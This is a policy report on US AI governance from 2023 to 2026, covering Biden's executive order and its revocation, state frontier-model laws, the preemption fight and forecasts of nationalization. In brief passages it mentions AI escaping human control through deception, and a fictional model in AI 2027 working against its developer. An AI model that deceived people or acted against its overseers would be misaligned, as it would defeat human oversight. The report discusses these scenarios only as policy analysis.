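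The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A company could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards to its model.

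Officials could not apply this definition to a model that did not yet exist, so the order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The American threshold for general models was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model in the earlier European example would have fallen well short of the American threshold. A company training on the same 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 830 billion parameters to reach it.

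A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, which means organized attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Running continuously at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity and would take longer. Officials would therefore know about the machines that could train a reportable model within weeks.

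The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. If a company's tests had shown that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would have learned of it, but the order gave them no power to stop the release.

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on any training run above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. It also noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty was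 aimed mainly at the next generation of models. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

Agencies finished many of the other tasks. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records four publications on AI safety and security that the institute, which writes technical standards, released on 26 July 2024. That was the last of the 270 days the order had allowed. In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security to fulfil one of the order's instructions, according to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. By the White House's own count, more than a hundred tasks were complete at the order's first anniversary.

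### Why Biden used an order

Biden had little prospect of getting an AI law through Congress. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which had spent three weeks of October 2023 without a speaker, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. An executive order needs only the president's signature, but a president can direct private companies only with powers Congress has already granted, so Biden's lawyers had to find existing laws that could support the order.

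Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, so the Commerce Department had to present safety testing as a question about the defence industry. The department argued in its Federal Register notice that arms manufacturers might build AI models into aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for such uses. It also argued that officials could use the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of more models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticized Biden for basing AI testing and reporting duties on a Cold War law.

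Under another part of the order, American cloud companies would have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden based this requirement on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

These borrowed powers were enough to collect information, but a licensing system or a new regulator would have needed a vote in Congress. The duties they supported were also easy to remove. A new president can revoke an order on his first day without holding a vote or giving a reason. A final regulation lasts longer, because an agency normally has to propose its repeal, take comments and justify the change well enough to survive a lawsuit. Repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress. The reporting system was partway from an order to a final regulation when the presidency changed hands. A bill to establish the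 safety institute by statute had cleared a Senate committee in the summer of 2024 but never became law.

### From the party platform to the Action Plan

In December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day in office. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform. They called the order dangerous, said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development based on free speech and human flourishing instead. Anyone writing about American AI policy from that summer on could therefore have taken the planned reversal into account.

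The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes the AI order in a single line, as the 59th of 78 cancelled measures. In the introduction, Trump criticises diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, and does not mention AI. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders, and to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AI.

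Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to strengthen America's global dominance in AI in order to promote "human flourishing", a phrase from the platform. Agencies had to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with this policy and suspend, revise or rescind them where appropriate.

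This second order created uncertainty about measures that had little to do with safety. Biden's order had also led to changes in immigration policy meant to attract AI specialists, and the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) could not tell at the time whether those changes would remain in place.

The replacement order required an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. The plan focused on removing regulations, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI abroad. But it also directed the renamed testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and called for research into interpreting and controlling AI systems and for preparations for AI incidents. At the launch, Trump said that AI brought peril as well as progress and that he wanted rules, "but they have to be smart", according to Egan, Michaels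 and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

Biden's officials would have recognized much of the plan's list of dangers, but companies now shared information about their models voluntarily. In November 2025, Egan and her colleagues, sympathetic critics at a Washington research group on national security, thought the voluntary arrangements would probably prove inadequate as companies had more to lose by being open. They wanted the government to prepare to make information sharing and testing compulsory if that happened, which would impose roughly the kind of duty that Trump had cancelled in January.

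### What ended and what survived

| Outcome | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | Compulsory reports on large models and clusters | Trump revoked the order behind them before the Commerce Department made a final rule |
| Ended | AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and model weights | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| Ended | Advisory board on AI safety at the Department of Homeland Security | The department dismissed its members in January 2025 |
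| Renamed | Safety institute | It got a new name and a more commercial mission in June 2025 |
| Renamed | Rules for agencies' own use of risky AI | New rules in April 2025 put "high-impact" AI in place of two older categories and still required testing |
| Kept | Technical guidance of July 2024 | It stayed available, though the Action Plan ordered changes to the framework it supplements |
| Kept | Earlier controls on chip exports to China | They stayed in force, with looser treatment of some chips |
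| Expanded | Data centres on federal land | Trump replaced Biden's order on the subject with his own |
| Expanded | Military purchases from AI companies | Four developers won contracts worth up to $200 million each by July 2025 |
| Expanded | AI in the national laboratories | Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 |

The legal powers behind Biden's order also survived. In March 2025 Trump told the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect. The Defense Production Act did not change, and in 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it against an AI company.

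Export policy is the hardest area to classify because parts of it moved in opposite directions. Five days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed most countries in a middle tier with limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was also the first American rule to restrict exports of the weights of the most powerful models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. That month the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, announced that it would drop the rule, saying that it burdened companies and insulted friendly countries.

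The older controls on chips remained in effect (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). On the day BIS dropped the rule, it also warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that someone would use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the activities this covers. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved customers in China. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a new draft rule, then under review inside the government, that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

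American work on AI safety continued after Trump revoked Biden's order, since the testers, the guidance and the voluntary agreements all remained. But the revocation ended the duty to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations just as that duty was about to matter. The threshold had covered almost no models while the order was in force. By outside estimates, the first model to exceed it was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation.

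### Retreat, or a change of direction?

The reversal can be read as contradicting the idea that government responses would escalate steadily. According to Egan and colleagues, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes, while GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take more than two hours. GPT-4 scored 36% on a test of PhD-level questions, and GPT-5 scored 85%. Over the same period, the federal government introduced compulsory reporting on frontier models and then abandoned it.

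Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, recalled in Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*, a look back at 2025, that this work would have been impossible without OpenAI's o3 model as a research assistant. AI had improved faster that year than he expected, though he already considered himself an optimist. Ignorance of what the models could do is not a good explanation for the plan's reliance on voluntary cooperation, because at least one of the people shaping the policy knew from daily use how capable they were. Aschenbrenner expected officials who saw what was happening to become frightened, but Ball, though uneasy about his own part in it, ended the year excited about the country's future.

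The other reading is that Trump removed safety rules while the national security state became more involved in AI. The military contracts support this reading, as does the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. In the order launching it, reproduced on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, Trump compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison for the project he forecast. However, the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research, and it leaves companies to develop frontier models.

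This reading fits the events of 2025 better, but export policy is a problem for it. Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE", and clearly expected the answer to be no. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A government that was steadily tightening its hold on a decisive military technology would probably not have done that. The administration's defenders would reply that Gulf countries which buy American chips won't depend on Chinese ones, which is also a national security aim. If so, national security can be a reason to spread the technology or to restrict it, so it is a poor guide to whether state control will grow.

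Whether government involvement grew in 2025 also depends on what counts as involvement. The government bought more AI, offered its land more generously and promoted the technology more actively, but it gave up some of its power to find out what developers were doing. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be "at the helm", and buying more from the companies does not give it that control. By this report's standard, the assumption of steady escalation is contradicted for compulsory oversight of frontier models and borne out for the government's own use of AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project cannot yet be tested. He expected a late and sudden change, so the events of 2025 fit his forecast, but so would almost any amount of inaction before his deadline.

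The reversal resulted directly from an election. Kamala Harris had helped to present Biden's AI policy and would very probably have kept the order, so the same models could have been subject to quite different federal rules in 2025. A scenario in which policy depends only on capability cannot account for that difference. Trump's AI measures, including the December 2025 order against state laws and the June 2026 order, are also executive orders, so the president who takes office in January 2029 could revoke them on the first day.

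## State laws in the United States and the fight over federal preemption

A president cannot revoke a state law the way he can an executive order. Eight months after Trump cancelled Biden's order, California wrote the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute. The American scenarios leave almost no room for state legislation of this kind. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the federal government and one company make the decisions, and state legislatures play no part in the story. A footnote on why the fictional company wants to stay on good terms with the president does include "preempting state legislation" among the favours the White House can do for it.

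Aschenbrenner also expected the federal government to decide AI policy. The California Senate had passed SB 1047, the first major frontier AI bill, on 21 May 2024, two weeks before he published *Situational Awareness*.

### How many laws, and about what

BSA, a software trade group, counted 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, of which 14 had become law by that September. It counted almost 700 in 2024, of which 113 became law. For 2025, another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The two groups may define an AI bill differently, so the increase from 2024 to 2025 is less certain than the increase from 2023 to 2024.

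Very few of these laws concern frontier models. In 2025, only California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set general safety duties for frontier developers. CCIA published its count in November, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. Adding that law brings the total to 132, of which these two make up about 1.5%.

Most of the other state laws deal with particular uses, such as deepfakes, hiring, health care and companion chatbots. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists an Oregon law that bars AI systems from using medical titles, and a Nevada law on political advertising. A California law in force since January 2026 is broader. If an AI system harms someone, the company that made or used it can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

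### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits, and its largest fines rose with the cost of the computing power used in training.

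The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, an argument that later became central to the campaign for preemption. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

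Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings, and wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it didn't justify leaving the largest models without rules.

Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more public information about safety practices, checks by outsiders, incident reports, and protection for employees who raise concerns. None of these measures would require the state to judge whether a model was safe enough to release.

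### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for not following it. Wiener dropped the first bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its shutdown requirement. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

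The maximum fine also fell. Under SB 1047, a first violation that led to harm could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $100 million for a model whose training compute cost $1 billion. Under SB 53, the limit is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties.

One duty in SB 53 addresses an important danger in *AI 2027*, where a fictional company keeps its best models for internal use. The company has promised to share models with the British institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so British officials don't know what it has built. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company's own summary is a weak safeguard, but officials would at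 least know that the company had considered the risk.

### New York, Utah and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, the New York bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators replace much of the text with provisions close to SB 53. The legislators kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI companies.

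| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Those training models with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Safety protocol, means of shutdown, yearly audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
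| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Much the same | Safety protocol, no release if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Hochul negotiated a weaker text |
| SB 53, California | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, protection for whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
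| RAISE Act, New York, final text | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Published framework, reports on new models, filings with the new office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In both states, the legislature first passed a bill that could have stopped a release, but the governor would accept only a law based on disclosure.

Other state legislatures then took up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill as combining California's two thresholds and 15-day deadline with a requirement that makers of large chatbots publish a plan for protecting children. A House committee passed the bill with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state senate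 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further. The bill did not stop Fiefia from winning the Republican primary in June, when he beat a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law that May, although CCIA had asked the governor to veto it. One part protects employees of large frontier developers when they report dangers. According to National Law Review, even the broadest state bills of 2026 avoided the kind of comprehensive regulation that legislatures had considered in 2024.

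California has also loosened some of its own rules. Its AI Transparency Act, a law on labelling AI-made content that was due to take effect in August 2026, required large providers to offer a tool for detecting such content. After businesses complained about technical difficulties, legislators voted to require a simpler tool that only verifies a provider's own disclosures.

### What preemption requires

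Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it is displacing. Courts can also infer preemption, for example if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress evidently meant to regulate the whole field alone. Either kind of preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation issued under one. Congress has passed no such statute on frontier models, so there is little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with.

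A federal law that preempts state law can set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If that requirement were a ceiling, New York could no longer demand reports within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, but the federal deadline would override a state's 30-day one.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

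In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but every part of it must affect federal spending or revenue. Senators therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

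Opposition to preemption was less complete than that vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected, and support for preemption did not recover quickly. House Republican leaders tried to attach it to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and gave up in early December.

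Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some of the money left over from a broadband program. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right that an order alone can't eliminate them, but lawsuits, funding conditions and agency rules might get rid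 of some if the courts allow it.

The first test came in Colorado, which in 2024 had passed the first general state AI law. The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. xAI sued in April 2026, claiming the law violated free speech and other constitutional rights. The Justice Department also sued, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. In May, before any judge had ruled on these claims, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the general duty of care.

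Colorado had doubts about its law before the order. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the law, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. Federal pressure probably affected how far and how quickly the state retreated.

In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its law. By the end of November no court had ruled on the FTC's theory. By then the Justice Department had also announced a new task force on "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that its listed duties include coordinating investigations and prosecutions, and that it takes over the department's "prior AI Task Force". It isn't clear whether that prior task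 force is the one set up to challenge state laws.

### The drafts in Congress

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's summary in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

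A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another objection came from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, who wrote that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. Most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require falls within the prohibited areas, so the bill would have preempted few of the 131 laws CCIA counted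 but much of what states had done about frontier models.

In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory safety tests, public findings on incidents, and a guarantee that states could keep their own rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), they also wanted countries to coordinate on the pace of AI and prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner had expected national officials, rather than state enforcers of consumer law, to raise that danger.

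After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline that changed the bill's standards from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

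The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to pass most bills over determined opposition. Trump could also veto the bill. At a discussion on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, questioned how comprehensive any law would be (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

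Treated as a prediction, the footnote in *AI 2027* was therefore partly right. It lists preemption as one of several things the White House could do for a company, and Trump's White House has tried to preempt state laws by almost every available route. But the White House lacks the power to do it alone and needs a statute. The footnote dismisses Congress as too slow and divided to stop the company, and Congress has been too slow to pass that statute as well.

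### Is one national rule better?

CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumption that state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports the figure.

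Schruers has a better argument about laws that conflict. Some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information the services would need to do so. He also worries that small businesses will leave states where compliance is too hard.

The frontier laws don't have this problem so far. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline, and also California's unless lives are in imminent danger. Small companies don't train models with 10^26 operations, and a developer with revenue above $500 million can afford to file several overlapping reports.

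Fiefia would make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. His own bill dealt with catastrophic risks, so his position is consistent only if states may act until Congress does. He objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Under a freeze, states would have to trust Congress to update its rules faster than they could, although Congress took more than three years after ChatGPT's release to produce this draft.

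### Why the states moved first

Fiefia says states stepped in because Congress had not acted. This explanation fits SB 53, which restored some of the reporting that Trump had cancelled, but not SB 1047, which Wiener introduced while Biden's order was in force, the month after the Commerce Department began collecting reports under it.

The rules of lawmaking probably matter more. Most state legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority, and in many states one party controls both chambers and the governorship. In California, for example, Democrats need no Republican votes. A bill that fails in one of the fifty legislatures can also pass in another, whereas one blocked vote in the US Senate stops a federal bill everywhere. States can easily copy one another, too, because a legislator with a small staff can start from California's definitions, as Fiefia evidently did.

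Kokotajlo predicted that Western governments would be deadlocked over propaganda, and his description also fits Congress well on AI regulation. But states can still legislate when Congress is deadlocked. A scenario that treats the United States as a single actor cannot represent this.

### Do large states set national rules?

People often claim that California regulates the whole country, because companies would rather follow its rules everywhere than make a separate product for each state. Car makers did this with California's exhaust standards. The claim is true of AI only if California's laws change what companies do elsewhere or other governments copy those laws.

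Lawmakers have clearly copied California's SB 53. Hochul cut New York's bill down to something close to it, Fiefia used SB 53's thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act has the same compute threshold. But Biden's executive order had already used that compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and California kept it.

The effect on companies is harder to measure. SB 53 has a national effect in the sense that several leading developers have their headquarters in California, and people in every state can read the safety frameworks they publish online. But most of these companies had already promised to publish such frameworks, at the Seoul summit or under the EU's Code of Practice, so much of what they publish would probably exist without the law. SB 53 added a penalty and confidential filings on internal use.

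Colorado and Texas show the limits of the claim. Colorado's general law of 2024 was much more ambitious, and that December the first draft of a Texas law resembled it. But by the time Texas passed its law in June 2025, the rules for private companies had shrunk to a list of prohibited purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. The stricter rule did not spread from Colorado, a mid-sized state, to Texas, the second-largest, and it did not last in Colorado either.

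California has therefore influenced national practice through a fairly cheap disclosure law that large companies could accept. No one yet knows whether a large state could impose a costly rule on the whole country, because the governors of California and New York each rejected the provision that would have tested this, a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

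## Nationalization: what was predicted and how far state control has gone

Several scenario writers expected national governments to take charge of AI companies. By early December 2026, no government had taken over a leading AI developer, and neither California nor New York had given itself the power to stop the release of a frontier model. The US government had, however, become one of the chipmaker Intel's largest shareholders. It had also threatened to force an AI company to supply the military without conditions, then shut the same company out of defence work.

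### What each writer predicted

In the passage Carrigan quotes, Bostrom forecast only that agencies would monitor AI researchers once scientists thought superintelligence was close. He wrote that a promising project "could then be promptly nationalized", meaning that a state would be able to do it, but he didn't estimate how likely this was.

Hogarth's *AI Nationalism* predicted that states would promote and protect their own AI companies. Despite the title, it did not forecast nationalization. A state can support its companies with subsidies, purchases and vetoes on foreign takeovers while leaving them in private hands.

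Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. All this would be under way by 2028 at the latest. He didn't think the state had to own anything. Researchers might end up working for the military, but he expected a smoother arrangement, such as a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

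The comparison with Boeing makes the forecast harder to score, because the Pentagon already buys from AI companies, and a generous reader could count that as fulfilling it. But Boeing and Lockheed remain separate companies that compete for orders. The merger, the trillions of dollars and the secure site distinguish Aschenbrenner's project from ordinary military purchasing, so those are the parts to check.

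In *AI 2027*, China goes further than the United States. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalize AI research by making companies share information. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and more than 80% of new AI chips go to a development zone beside a nuclear power plant.

The American government in the story gets involved more slowly. According to a footnote that Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Pentagon's first contract with the leading company, OpenBrain, avoids most procurement rules and carries the military's highest priority rating. In February 2027 someone in the cabinet suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staff member writes the president a memo with options up to full nationalization. The president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, so he only adds security requirements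 to the contract. A few months later everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance.

In the scenario AI 2027, US officials draw up an emergency plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In October, after a leaked memo suggests that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint oversight committee. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

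How far state control goes in AI 2027 depends on the ending. In the slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects. A passage quoted in a forum discussion, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, describes the president using the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A critic in that discussion reads this as something like a business plan for OpenAI, since the company under state supervision would get its competitors' staff and hardware. The critic has a fair point about the politics, because a company might welcome this kind of state control and even lobby for it.

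In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, rejected the idea of a single national project. It expected soft nationalization, in which officials use one policy tool after another as their security concerns grow and treat full ownership as a last resort. It listed thirteen groups of such tools. It argued that full nationalization would be difficult because several owners of leading laboratories were worth more than a trillion dollars each, their laboratories were tightly integrated with the rest of the business, and American officials generally preferred private competition. One reader objected that these obstacles matter only while officials think of AI as an ordinary technology. He thought a sufficiently frightened government would overcome them.

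### The forms of control and the law behind them

A government can influence an AI company in many ways without owning it. The table lists the main ones roughly from weakest to strongest and shows how far the US government had taken each by early December 2026.

| Form of control | Legal basis | Main limit | Furthest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Procurement law and special authority for prototypes | The company can refuse the terms | Awards of up to $200 million each to four developers |
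| Security rules | Export control law and laws on government supply chains | They cover exports and government work, not a company's other sales | Chip export controls; exclusion of Anthropic from defence work |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Officials can't block a release | Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Equity stakes | Various grant and loan programmes | The government gets only the rights in the deal | 9.9% of Intel |
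| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act | It is unclear whether officials can demand a changed product | A threat against Anthropic |
| Ownership | An act of Congress, or a purchase from willing owners | The government must pay fair compensation | None for an AI developer |

Testing could move up this list if it became compulsory. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had once mocked. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, worried that the regulator and the customer could become hard to tell apart if evaluation moved from civilian bodies to the national security agencies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026).

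The Defense Production Act is weaker than its role in *AI 2027* suggests. It lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The original law also let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. He might be able to order a data centre's owner to run OpenBrain's work first, but he would probably need a new law to take the data centre and give it to OpenBrain.

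In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president seizing an AI company would face the same precedent, and the Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners a fair price.

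### Government money and private money

The Pentagon has been buying from frontier developers since the summer of 2025, more than a year before it does so in *AI 2027*. It wants to spend much more, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a system that links the armed forces' sensors and commanders. According to 24/7 Wall St., $46 billion of this is for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", spread over several years, and for putting frontier models on the department's own platform. Congress can cut the request.

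The government is also getting more computers of its own. Solstice, the largest system planned for the Energy Department's laboratories, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the department designed it with Oracle, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET (2025)). In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 2.5 million older Nvidia chips by late 2025. Even if each Solstice chip does the work of two or three older ones, Solstice would have about a tenth of OpenBrain's capacity.

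Although Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his second day in office, the data-centre venture is private. Its first equity investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. Trump offered help with permits and electricity but no federal money, and the government got no share in the venture.

Private investors have been willing to spend far more on AI than the government has. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one recent funding round, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). That is more than the Pentagon's whole multi-year request for its AI arsenal. One investor in the round was MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund helped found. A fund backed by a foreign government now owns part of a leading American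 developer, while the American government has so far only talked about owning one.

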